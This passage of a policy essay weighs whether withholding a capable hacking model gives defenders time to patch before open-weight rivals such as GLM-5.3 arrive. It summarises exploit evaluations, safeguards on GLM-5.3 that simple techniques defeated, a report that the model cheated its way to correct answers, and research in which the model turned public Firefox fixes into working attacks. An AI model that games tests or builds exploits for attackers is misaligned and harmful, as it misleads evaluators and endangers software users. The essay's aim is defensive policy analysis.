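| Influence operations | Closed models, with some reported use of local open-weight ones | No |
| Sexual images | Altered open image models, and Grok in early 2026 | No |
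| Research relevant to biological weapons | Closed models, sometimes weaker ones because of filters | Unclear, since no attack is on record |

Most recorded cases of misuse involve closed models that anyone could buy and that were capable enough for the task. Very little recorded misuse involves a restricted first model such as Mythos Preview, which suggests that the first model does not cause most deliberate harm, at least when its developer limits access. The record shows open-weight followers causing most of the harm only in the case of sexual images.

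That may be changing, but the newest hacking cases Anthropic has reported end in August 2026, the month Z.ai released GLM-5.3, so they cover almost none of the period in which criminals could download a model close to Mythos Preview.

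## How much preparation a delay allows

If open-weight followers cause most of the misuse, the months before they arrive are useful mainly for preparation. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls this period an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. During the buffer, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, but most attackers cannot do it yet.

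### Toner's case against lasting nonproliferation

Toner agrees that AI could make it much easier to hack power grids or release new biological weapons, that some people would try, and that society cannot yet reliably stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that governments must indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading.

As a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, gets cheaper, a government that wants to keep it from everyone has to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could watch a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Controls would become more invasive and less effective.

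Toner would use the buffer to strengthen society's defences. Against hacking, governments could train the operators of critical infrastructure, help build the best models into common security software, and plan for recovery from a major attack. Against biological weapons, they could expand the screening of DNA orders, fund vaccines and antivirals that work against many diseases, stockpile protective equipment, and improve disease monitoring. She is not an expert in either field and offers these only as examples.

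She sees two ways to lengthen the buffer. One is to delay wide release, and she supports the present pattern of open equivalents following private models after some months. The other is to forecast dangerous abilities earlier. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* (2026) gives some evidence that forecasting can work. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the top score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified would rise from about 60% to 87% in a year. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos Preview later scored 93%. But a hospital can't learn from a coding score which attacks to prepare for.

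Toner warns that the buffer may be too short. A new technique, for example, could suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. She limits her argument to misuse because society has far less experience with machines that might escape human control.

### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to decide how to use the time. They define adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI capability without changing the capability or how far it has spread. They distinguish three kinds of measure, using the example of a criminal who uses AI to write spear-phishing messages and steal secrets from an arms manufacturer. In spear phishing, an attacker writes a convincing message to a particular person to get a password or a file.

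- Avoidance makes people less likely to attempt the attack. The company can hide its employees' names and contact details, and governments can make punishment more likely.
- Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train staff, flag suspicious emails, and let only a few people open sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval.
- Remedy limits the damage after a theft. The company can keep false documents among the real ones, so that a foreign buyer cannot trust what it gets. Governments can also make it less attractive for the company's engineers to work for that buyer, who may need knowledge that nobody wrote down.

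*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter account by one of the same researchers, applies the method to financial scams. Here defence includes better spam filters and public warnings, and remedy could mean insurance or compensation for victims.

These measures take very different amounts of time. A company can add a warning to suspicious emails fairly quickly, but a national compensation scheme needs money and probably a new law.

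Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, then carries it out and measures whether it worked. The last step often stalls because too few people understand the problem, the responsible organisations lack money or skills, or countries fail to coordinate. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely known. If AI followed that pattern, even a delay of several years would be too short to prepare.

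### Comparing the lag with adaptation time

A simple formula shows how much of the work defenders can finish before an open-weight follower arrives. If L is the lag in months and T is the typical adaptation time, then:

share of targets protected = 1 − e^(−L/T)

After T months, defenders have protected about 63% of the targets. The table compares a lag of six months with one of nine.

| Typical adaptation time T | Protected after 6 months | Protected after 9 months | Gain in percentage points |
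|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 99.8% | Over 99.9% | 0.2 |
| 3 months | 86% | 95% | 9 |
| 7 months | 58% | 72% | 15 |
| 12 months | 39% | 53% | 13 |
| 24 months | 22% | 31% | 9 |
| 60 months | 10% | 14% | 4 |

Extra time helps defenders most when they need about as long to adapt as the lag lasts. Adding three months to a six-month lag helps less if defenders adapt much faster, because they have nearly finished by then, or much more slowly, because they make little progress in three months.

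A useful forecast has the same effect as a longer lag if defenders act on it. Starting late has the same effect as a shorter lag. If T is three months and defenders spend the first four months of a six-month lag agreeing on a plan, they protect 49% of targets instead of 86%.

The curve is based on the assumption that every unprotected target has the same chance of becoming protected each month. In practice, the easiest targets to protect are usually protected first, and the hardest may never be. A legal requirement may also protect hardly any targets until the day it takes effect.

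The share of targets protected can also be a poor guide to the harm prevented. Suppose there are ten DNA suppliers, and a terrorist needs just one that doesn't screen its orders. If each supplier has an independent 86% chance of screening after six months, the chance that all ten do is 23%. After nine months, those chances rise to 95% and 60%. The extra three months therefore help much more than a reader would expect from the nine-point rise in the table.

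The formula also treats the lag as certain, but attackers may steal a model or find an equivalent sooner. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, estimates the chance that selected defenders finish both before attackers get a substitute and before the public release. If W is the planned delay in months and S is the average time attackers need to get a substitute, then:

chance of success = S / (S + T) × (1 − e^(−W × (1/S + 1/T)))

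If the delay and T are both six months, the simple formula estimates that 63% of targets will be protected. If attackers also take six months on average to get a substitute, Commey's formula gives defenders a 43% chance of finishing in time.

In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average to prepare, attackers need three months to get a substitute, and the planned delay is one year. The defenders' chance of success is 11%. Even an endless delay would barely improve it, because attackers usually get a substitute long before defenders finish.

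### Patching software

Real adaptation times vary widely even within cybersecurity. Verizon, the American telecoms company, publishes an annual study of data breaches. In the 2026 edition, organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw completely, up from 32 days a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. The figures cover flaws that attackers were already known to be using, as listed by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), an American government body.

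Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38%, according to CyberScoop. If the exponential curve held, a median fix time of 43 days would mean a T of about two months, and organisations would fix about 95% of these flaws within six months. The 43-day median probably leaves out many flaws that they never finished fixing.

*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) gives more detail on the slow tail. Qualys, the security company where Abbasi works, gave Verizon more than a billion records of organisations fixing flaws. Four weeks after CISA listed a flaw, 35% of the affected instances were still open. If fixes had continued at the same rate, about 12% would have remained open after eight weeks and 4% after twelve. Instead, the share levelled off at 9%, or roughly 47 million instances with no prospect of a fix soon.

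Old equipment is one reason for such a tail. According to CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), manufacturers no longer write security updates for some of the routers, firewalls and similar devices that connect a network to the internet, so their owners have to replace them. Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* reports that American civilian agencies have three months to list their unsupported devices, a year to remove those already past their support date, and 18 months to remove all the devices they identified. Private companies have no such deadline.

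All these times start once the flaw is known. When a model finds an unknown flaw, someone first has to confirm it and write a patch. This can be slow even with expert help. By 22 May, volunteers and companies had patched only 75 of the roughly 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported through Project Glasswing, according to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* (2026).

Once a patch is public, attackers can study it to learn about the flaw it fixes. CISA (2026) warns that AI may leave defenders even less time between a patch's release and the first attacks. HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive Improving How Federal Agencies Prioritize the Reduction* reports that the agency's new directive shortens the federal deadline for fixing flaws to three days and gives priority to the most dangerous ones. A delay of several months can help defenders clear old flaws and set up automatic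 updates, but they will still have to install each new patch within days.

### Screening DNA orders and replacing weak logins

A company that makes synthetic DNA can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. Many suppliers did this voluntarily before AI became a major concern, but getting the others to do it is harder.

The American attempt shows how long that can take. President Biden ordered the government to develop screening rules in October 2023, and the White House published them in April 2024. From April 2025, 18 months after the order, they were to apply to buyers with federal research funding. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace them. Even without that order, the rules would have left out buyers who did not use federal money.

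Toner thought the buffer had already begun for one biological danger, models that help novices create known pathogens. She cited OpenAI's statement that its models were close to giving such help. For a defence that takes more than a year to organise, an early warning like this may be more useful than a few extra months before open release.

Replacing weak identity checks can take longer still. Many organisations protect accounts with a password and a code sent by text message, but a phisher can trick someone into revealing both. A physical security key is safer because it works only with the genuine website. In January 2022, the White House budget office gave federal agencies 32 months, until the end of September 2024, to move their staff to logins that resist phishing.

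| Defence | Adaptation time | Does it fit within a six-month lag? |
|---|---|---|
| Installing an available patch | Median of 43 days | Mostly, except for the slow tail |
| Replacing unsupported network devices | 12 to 18 months for American federal agencies | No |
| Requiring DNA screening | 18 months planned, for federally funded buyers | No |
| Replacing weak staff logins | 32 months for American federal agencies | No |

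AISI found that open models lag by four to seven months on hacking tasks, and only patching fits within that time. The times for the other preparations are official deadlines, not measurements, so some organisations may finish much earlier and others may miss them.

Work that does not fit within the lag can still be partly complete when it ends. Suppose agencies replace a constant share of the remaining devices each month and have finished 95% by the 18-month deadline. T is then about six months, so they would replace 63% within a six-month lag and 78% within nine. For logins with a 32-month deadline, the same assumption gives a T of nearly 11 months, and agencies would protect 43% within six months and 57% within nine. Three more months therefore add about 14 percentage points to these slow defences, but only about four to patching an ordinary flaw. A longer lag is most useful for the replacement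 work that organisations tend to postpone.

### The case for keeping capabilities from rogue actors

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would put more effort into preventing access. They argue that terrorists are less predictable than states, so governments should limit what terrorists can do. They credit export controls with helping to make disasters from nuclear, chemical and biological weapons rare.

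The main proposal from Hendrycks and colleagues is to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and the buyer, and inspectors would check that the chips stayed where the owner said they were. Chips could also measure their own location, switch themselves off if moved to a forbidden country, and need regular permission to keep working.

A correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to train a model and its scores on standard tests supports this. But a fixed capability can still get cheaper. Toner thinks chip controls could limit who builds the huge computing clusters that train the most advanced models, but that they are useless for stopping someone from running eight chips in a basement. Saxe estimates that GLM-5.2 needs about that many.

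The case for restriction is stronger when a single successful attack would be catastrophic. Most patients are better off if 86% of hospitals can withstand ransomware, but a determined terrorist can still look for a DNA supplier that doesn't screen its orders when 86% of them do. Resilience against a biological attack has to be nearly complete or include remedies, such as vaccines, that work after an outbreak begins. Until defenses reach that level, even a temporary restriction could prevent a great deal of harm.

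### The case for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that governments could keep such restrictions limited. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they argue that nuclear controls worked to some extent because enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck, while the main techniques for building AI are widely known. To keep capabilities from spreading, a government would need to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps control what researchers publish. One breakthrough that made training cheaper could still make these controls fail, and the harm would be greater if society had not prepared.

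They point to earlier attempts to restrict software. The American government once controlled exports of encryption and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released an encryption program. It later relaxed the controls, and encryption became the basis of secure online banking and shopping.

Kapoor and Narayanan also note that defenders have long benefited from free automated tools for finding software flaws. This precedent is less reassuring for models that can also carry out the later steps of an attack. They themselves expect a difficult transition and recall that teenagers took down major websites before internet security improved.

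Resilience is politically difficult, as its advocates acknowledge. It needs legislatures to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of local organisations to act. A president can restrict a few AI companies much more easily, and the companies bear most of the cost. Governments may therefore choose restrictions even where resilience would prevent more harm.

The two camps agree on more than their language suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. Toner finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open release by a year or two rather than prevent it permanently. The camps disagree mainly about what to do once almost anyone can get equivalent models.

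The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* offers a compromise by making the acceptable risk of a release depend on how well society can absorb it. The same model could be too dangerous to publish today but acceptable after defences improve. This would give governments a reason to pay for those defences, though someone would still have to measure how well they work.

### Who gets access and who pays

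A delay achieves little if only a few defenders can use it. Suppose T is three months but only a tenth of targets have access to the tools they need. After six months, defenders have protected less than 9% of all targets. Three more months would add less than one percentage point, while doubling the number of targets with access would add almost nine. Companies that make widely used software are an important exception, because one repair can protect millions of customers who never had access to the model, although those customers still have to install the update.

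Restricting access to a model can delay defenders more than attackers. Commey notes that a state agency or a rich criminal group may steal the model, train a copy on its answers or buy access through a middleman. A small hospital probably cannot do any of these. In his main example, which uses assumed figures, sophisticated attackers take about 13 months to get a substitute for the restricted model and ordinary defenders about 17.

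Commey then compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate open release with safeguards was best in 44% of them, early access for selected defenders followed by open release in 31%, keeping the model under the developer's control in 18%, and open release with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they changed when he allowed a wider range of assumptions. Control by the developer was then best in 32% of combinations, almost level with open release with safeguards. The result does show that a delay is not automatically better than immediate release, especially if few defenders get access during it.

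Access to a model also helps little unless people can act on what it finds. Aspen Digital argues that finding flaws is no longer the main bottleneck. Some open-source maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they could not keep up. Many other defenders have no experience judging whether a reported flaw is real, so they need training and help as well as a model. Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* describes a similar backlog in programmes that pay outsiders to report flaws, which has forced some to close, including the one for cURL, a common data-transfer tool.

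Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restrictions on models could divert funds and political attention from improving the systems that attackers target. Aspen Digital thinks this has already happened in the United States, where the government restricted models but gave too little help to operators of critical infrastructure.

More money may not be enough if the work grows faster than organisations can do it. In 2025, organisations fixed 63.7 million instances of flaws before CISA listed them as under attack, 30% more than the year before. But the total number of instances rose by 78%, so the share fixed early fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. Abbasi concludes that hiring more people cannot close the gap and that organisations need automatic repairs. Qualys sells security tools, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its records do show that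 early fixes grew more slowly than the number of instances.

Those records predate Mythos Preview. If AI finds flaws faster than organisations can hire staff or automate patching, the adaptation time for patching, T, will rise. If T rose from two months to four, the share of flaws fixed within six months would fall from 95% to 78%, and the lag would have to double to a year to bring the share back to 95%.

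## From Claude Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3: a test of the delay

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights around 28 August, a little under five months after Anthropic's announcement. Installing an available patch usually takes less time than that, but replacing old equipment or weak logins takes much longer.

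### Why Anthropic restricted the model

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then build a working exploit for it. Anthropic worried most about exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into parts of an attack and combine them into a complete one. This ability was one of the main reasons Anthropic restricted the model's release.

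*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presented Project Glasswing as a response to the model's skill. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, in the newsletter The Batch, Anthropic feared attacks on the software that runs banks, hospitals, transport and energy supplies. The company hoped that AI developers, software companies, volunteers and governments would fix potential problems before the next generation of models reached users.

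Outside tests support Anthropic's description of the model's exploit skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some people had seen no difference between the two models, partly because they relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Glasswing's members received.

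Earlier models were already good at finding flaws, so there was less evidence of a jump in that skill. The restriction therefore mainly withheld the ability to build exploits.

### Z.ai's two-week hold

Z.ai briefly followed parts of Anthropic's approach. Baptista and Chen of Reuters reported that it gave GLM-5.3 to selected partners first and said only verified users would get the model's most sensitive hacking functions. It also added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Gabriel Wagner, who studies AI governance at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told them he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly delayed an open release for safety reasons before.

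Two weeks is long enough to test a model and warn a few partners, but the median patching time is 43 days, so most organisations could not have acted on the warning in time.

Z.ai presented the release as an alternative to Anthropic's approach. It argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too, and offered to check selected open-source projects for flaws. Axios reported Z.ai's claim that its models had found more than 2,400 flaws, more than 1,000 of them rated high or critical.

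### Whether GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview

Five organisations have published results for GLM-5.3, but they used different tests and compared it with different models:

| Evaluator | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | CyberGym | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Z.ai | ExploitBench | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Z.ai | Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
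| CAISI | ExploitBench, best of three attempts | About 61% | None on the same terms |
| Anthropic | Attempts that produced a working exploit | 50 of 410 | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | ExploitBench, one attempt per task | 52.1% | Claude Opus 4.8: 32.6% |
| Irregular | Multi-stage attacks finished at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a separate test |

Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a newer model that Anthropic released to vetted organisations in June. Epoch AI considers Mythos 5 modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 could therefore match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April, and still trail Anthropic's best model in August.

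GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5 on only one test, CyberGym, and that result reveals little. In CyberGym, a model receives a description of an old flaw and has to make the program crash. A technical note by noze, *GLM-5.3*, points out that this is different from finding a flaw. It cites the benchmark's paper, in which people checked 759 crashes and confirmed only nine new flaws. The best models also score close to the maximum, so a lead of 0.7 points could easily come from the test itself rather than from a difference in ability.

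ExploitBench is closer to what worried Anthropic. GLM-5.3 scored far below Mythos 5 on it, but close to the 57% that CAISI reported for Mythos Preview. High scores help Z.ai advertise its model, but outside tests gave similar results. CAISI got a higher score, 61%, partly because it counted the best of three attempts on each task.

The Japanese news article *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes how easily a tester could have missed this ability. When Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, first ran ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 out of 16, well below its predecessor, GLM-5.2. The records showed that the model had submitted nothing for scoring in 32 of the 41 tasks. The institute changed three settings that control how the test software passes the model's earlier reasoning back to it, and the score rose to 8.34. The institute does not know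 how much each change contributed.

The first result alone would have made GLM-5.3 look harmless. The institute warns that failing to observe an ability in one setup does not show that an open-weight model lacks it, because attackers can choose their own tools and settings. The whole corrected run cost about $679, or $17 per task.

An average score also doesn't show how often a model completes the most serious kind of exploit. In the Japanese test, GLM-5.3 reached the top stage, the ability to run any code, on 7 of the 41 tasks. GLM-5.2 never reached it, while the best closed models had averaged 20 tasks in July.

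Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. *GLM-5.3*, a post on the hosting company Donweb's blog, gives the counts as 50 and 56 out of 410. If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least that much about half the time.

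Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the result supports Anthropic's argument that such models need safeguards. But the company gains nothing commercially by reporting that a free model nearly equals one of its own. Fasano and colleagues also found that the simple techniques that defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards did not work on safeguarded Claude models. This comparison deserves more caution, because Anthropic was judging its own product.

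The results were different for long attacks. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave GLM-5.3 simulated attacks in which each stage depends on earlier ones. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that GLM-5.3 refused none of them and finished three, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open-weight model.

Mythos Preview had finished 29.2% of its runs on the same benchmark. Irregular's result for GLM-5.3 counts scenarios finished at least once instead of runs, but even if GLM-5.3 had finished those three scenarios every time, it would have completed only 3/13, or 23%, of its runs. It therefore did worse than Mythos Preview on this test, unless Irregular changed the scenarios between the two evaluations. Irregular has ties to Z.ai's competitors, since Anthropic and OpenAI publish its results for their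 own models.

All these tests may overstate how well models would do against unfamiliar software. In a separate Irregular test, GLM-5.3 had to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. Code memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs the researchers examined. Closed models also use memorized code, so this affects comparisons between models less than it affects estimates of real danger. ExploitBench has a similar weakness because its flaws are already public. It also tests one part of a browser without the browser's other protections.

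GLM-5.3 therefore roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits for known flaws, but not at carrying out a long attack by itself. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American models, while Barry put it six to seven months behind by October. Its ability to build exploits is probably most useful to skilled attackers, who can plan the stages of an attack themselves.

Some earlier claims that an open-weight model had caught up rested on much weaker evidence. In the summer, SecureWorld's *Alert* said that GLM-5.2 had "matched" Mythos at finding bugs. The main evidence was a test for one kind of flaw, which lets a person open someone else's private records. GLM-5.2 scored about 39% and Claude Code 32 to 37%. The article warned that this was one specific skill.

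### What Glasswing achieved

Glasswing's members found more than 10,000 flaws in important software, which Fasano and colleagues describe as a head start over attackers. Epoch AI found an effect in public records, where the number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations recorded was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May.

Several members described large benefits. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said leading models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, maker of the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers, though the model found no new kinds of flaw.

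The maintainers of cURL got much less from Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw in their code and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Experts and other AI tools had already checked cURL more thoroughly than most projects, so others probably had more flaws left to find.

Mythos Preview's contribution is hard to separate from the effect of the funding that came with it. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use, and OpenAI started a similar programme called Daybreak. Defenders with that budget might have found many of the same flaws using older models. The security start-up AISLE says some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview could test its findings by building exploits, and Cloudflare and cURL's maintainers reported few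 false alarms. Having few false alarms saves maintainers time even if an older model could have found the same flaws.

Finding a flaw protects users only once someone fixes it. By 22 May, 98 days before GLM-5.3's weights came out, maintainers had patched only 14% of the serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported. If they kept fixing the remaining flaws at the same rate, they would have patched between 38% and 57% of all the reported flaws by the time the weights came out. The lower figure assumes that Anthropic reported every flaw on 7 April, and the higher one that it reported them at an even pace from then until 22 May.

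The true share could be outside that range. Maintainers may have fixed the easiest flaws first, or they may have worked faster as companies sent help. Large companies can repair their own products more quickly than volunteers can. Even so, a substantial share of these serious open-source flaws was probably still unpatched when an open-weight model that could exploit some of them arrived.

Most defenders were never in the programme, which covered about 200 organisations by June. A hospital outside it could benefit from the members' repairs, but it couldn't use Mythos Preview to check its own systems. Z.ai aimed its offer of free checks at projects like those Glasswing had left out, but made it only two weeks before attackers could download the same model.

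Attackers did not have to wait the full 143 days for similar abilities either, because GPT-5.5 came only weeks after Mythos Preview. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI took this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. But attackers using GPT-5.5 had to get past OpenAI's safeguards and risked being caught. For many crimes, even an older open model may have been enough. Saxe argues that most of the criminal economy isn't held back by any one task, so a model that helps a little with many tasks, such as GLM-5.2, could already change it.

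The delay therefore kept one particular combination from attackers, an exploit builder at Mythos Preview's level that nobody could monitor.

### The gap between publishing a fix and delivering it

Open-source projects often publish a fix before users receive it as an update, which gives attackers time to study it. Turning a fix into an attack used to take expertise and time, so few attackers did it.

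In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this work. They gave it only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model produced a working attack, a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

The computing for each successful attack cost about $1,000. But the researchers spent over $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, much of it on preparing a realistic test environment, so an attacker starting from nothing might have had to spend more than $1,000. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. No provider's safeguards stopped them, including Z.ai's own.

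Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed after about the same total spending. The researchers don't think this proves that Chrome is safe from a stronger open model or a more skilled user. The attacks on the latest Firefox versions relied on another flaw that nobody had made public. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, so future attacks of this kind should be harder.

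Both browsers now release weekly updates. Suppose a developer publishes repairs at random times during the week, and each one reaches users with the next update. An attacker who needs 48 hours to build an exploit can finish before the update for five in seven repairs, or 71%. One who needs 12 hours can do so for 93%. With daily updates, the 48-hour attacker would always finish too late, but the 12-hour attacker would still be in time for half the repairs. Real gaps can be longer, because some repairs spend time in test versions first and people don't always install updates immediately.

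This weakness limits what a longer delay could achieve. Even if defenders had used the 143 days to fix every flaw they found, they would find new ones later and publish new repairs. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping repairs private until the update is ready and by moving them out of test versions faster. A delay is useful mainly if it gives developers time to make lasting changes like these to how they release software.

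Ament and colleagues say they make no claim about whether open-weight models help attackers more than defenders overall. In this case, defenders learned of a weakness because researchers could use GLM-5.3 freely, but attackers could have done the same work without telling Mozilla.

### The disclosures of October 2026

In October, so many critical flaws became public that people began to call the month "Black October". The flaws included PHP2Shell and one involving GitLab, a service for storing and developing code. Lambert describes an exponential rise in reported flaws and an increase in reported hacks. He also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the specialists who respond to attacks were under strain.

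It is unclear how many of these flaws people found with AI, or which models they used. The timing fits several explanations. GLM-5.3 had been available for about two months, but Anthropic was also opening access to more security professionals, and OpenAI had released stronger models. People may also have found some of the flaws through work that began under Glasswing, since companies often don't announce a flaw until a fix is ready.

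A disclosure is also different from an attack. When a researcher reports a flaw and the developer fixes it, the count of known flaws goes up and the software gets safer. A rise in disclosures could mean that defenders are succeeding, although after each announcement attackers can try to use the flaw before people install the fix. Lambert takes the strain on responders as a sign that "the system" is working. That is a generous reading, because a team that is too busy with one emergency may miss the next.

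The documented harm from GLM-5.3 is small so far. By 6 October, more than a month after its weights came out, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, according to Donweb's *GLM-5.3*. The Binance theft later that month is little evidence about open-weight models, because the hijacked AI tool was Binance's own. Lambert adds that cryptocurrency companies have suffered large thefts for years.

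There are a few signs that attackers use open tools. In August, before GLM-5.3's weights were public, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found that someone used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. 日本時事新聞 also mentions reports of attackers running an open-weight model on cloud computers they had taken over.

A quiet month would be weak evidence even if attackers were already using GLM-5.3 heavily, because victims often discover attacks late. Suppose attacks happen at a steady rate after the release, and each one takes an average of m months to become public. After t months, the share that has become public is:

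share = 1 − (m / t) × (1 − e^(−t/m))

If m is three months, only 19% of the attacks before 6 October would have been public by that date, and 28% of those before 30 October. Someone would still have to work out which model the attackers had used. But a disaster that shut down hospitals or banks would be obvious at once, so the lack of one is better evidence than the lack of reported thefts or spying.

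### The April forecasts

Several people predicted in April that a model like Mythos Preview would do great damage if attackers had it. Lambert later collected some of their statements:

- Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, said that "it would be an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got the model.
- Anthropic wrote that such abilities would soon spread and that the effects on economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".
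- Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, expected attackers to gain new exploits for nearly all software and wrote that "it would be chaos".

Other forecasts were more modest and easier to check. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) expected attackers to make more use of known but unpatched flaws, which would raise the risk of large disruptions and data breaches over the following months. In June, Epoch AI wrote that wide access to such abilities would probably force organisations to patch much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. The Firefox experiment supports the point about patching speed, although it doesn't show that criminals have used the opportunity.

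On 6 October, Lambert argued that the alarm had been wrong, because GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that people feared and little seemed to have changed. He also wrote that the world would have been "more or less fine" if someone had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He thought such a release would have clearly increased security incidents, but by speeding up an existing trend rather than creating a new kind of danger.

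He partly withdrew the claim on 30 October, after the wave of disclosures. He now expected an expensive and difficult change in how the whole industry handles software, and he was no longer sure that "fine" was the right word for it. He also gave more credit to the AI safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability but not collapse. But he still thought that people would manage, and that the chaos had so far been limited to companies running large digital services.

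The two sides were partly arguing about different events. Wiblin and Mowshowitz described what would happen if attackers got Mythos Preview in April, before defenders had prepared. GLM-5.3 came out in late August, after defenders had spent months repairing software, and it was worse than Mythos Preview at long attacks. So the lack of a disaster in September doesn't directly refute their forecasts. Anthropic's forecast did cover later models held by others, but "could be severe" is too vague for two months of evidence to disprove.

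The slow pace of repairs gives Lambert some support, though. If maintainers had patched only about half of the serious flaws Anthropic reported, the software exposed to GLM-5.3 in August still had many of the flaws it had in April. That makes it harder to credit the repairs for the quiet that followed. But the repairs' effect also depends on which flaws maintainers fixed, because repairing a few in browsers and operating systems that billions of people use could prevent more harm than repairing hundreds in obscure programs.

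Attackers also need time to find servers to run a new model, build software around it and choose targets. The two months between GLM-5.3's release and the end of October are therefore a poor guide to what would have happened in the seven months after a release in April.

### Without a comparison world

Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2026 if Anthropic had not restricted Mythos Preview. One can imagine at least two scenarios, and they lead to different judgements.

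Lambert's claim is about a world in which Anthropic, or a thief, publishes the weights in April. But Anthropic had never published the weights of its leading models, so its realistic alternative was to sell Mythos Preview as an ordinary service with safeguards. Criminals would then have had to get past the safeguards, while many more defenders could have used the model. The restriction could therefore look wise compared with open weights and still have achieved little compared with a monitored service. GPT-5.5 was such a service, and Epoch AI noted in June that its launch had not led to a catastrophe.

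The restriction may also have delayed the follower. If Mythos Preview had been on general sale, developers might have distilled an equivalent open-weight model from its answers before August. But Anthropic's filters might have blocked the most useful answers anyway, so the restriction could account for anything from none of the 143 days to several months of them.

Other events make the period hard to interpret. OpenAI paid for its own defensive programme, Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights in July, and the break-in at Hugging Face made many companies aware of the danger of AI attacks. Each of these could have changed how well defenders were prepared in August, whatever Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

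Researchers could still measure part of the effect. They could run GLM-5.3 on the 7 April and 28 August versions of the same programs and count the flaws it can exploit in each. They could then compare the change in programs whose developers had access to Mythos Preview with the change in similar programs whose developers did not. If, for example, the number of exploitable flaws fell by 60% in the programs with access and by 25% in the others, the difference of 35 percentage points would be an estimate of what early access added.

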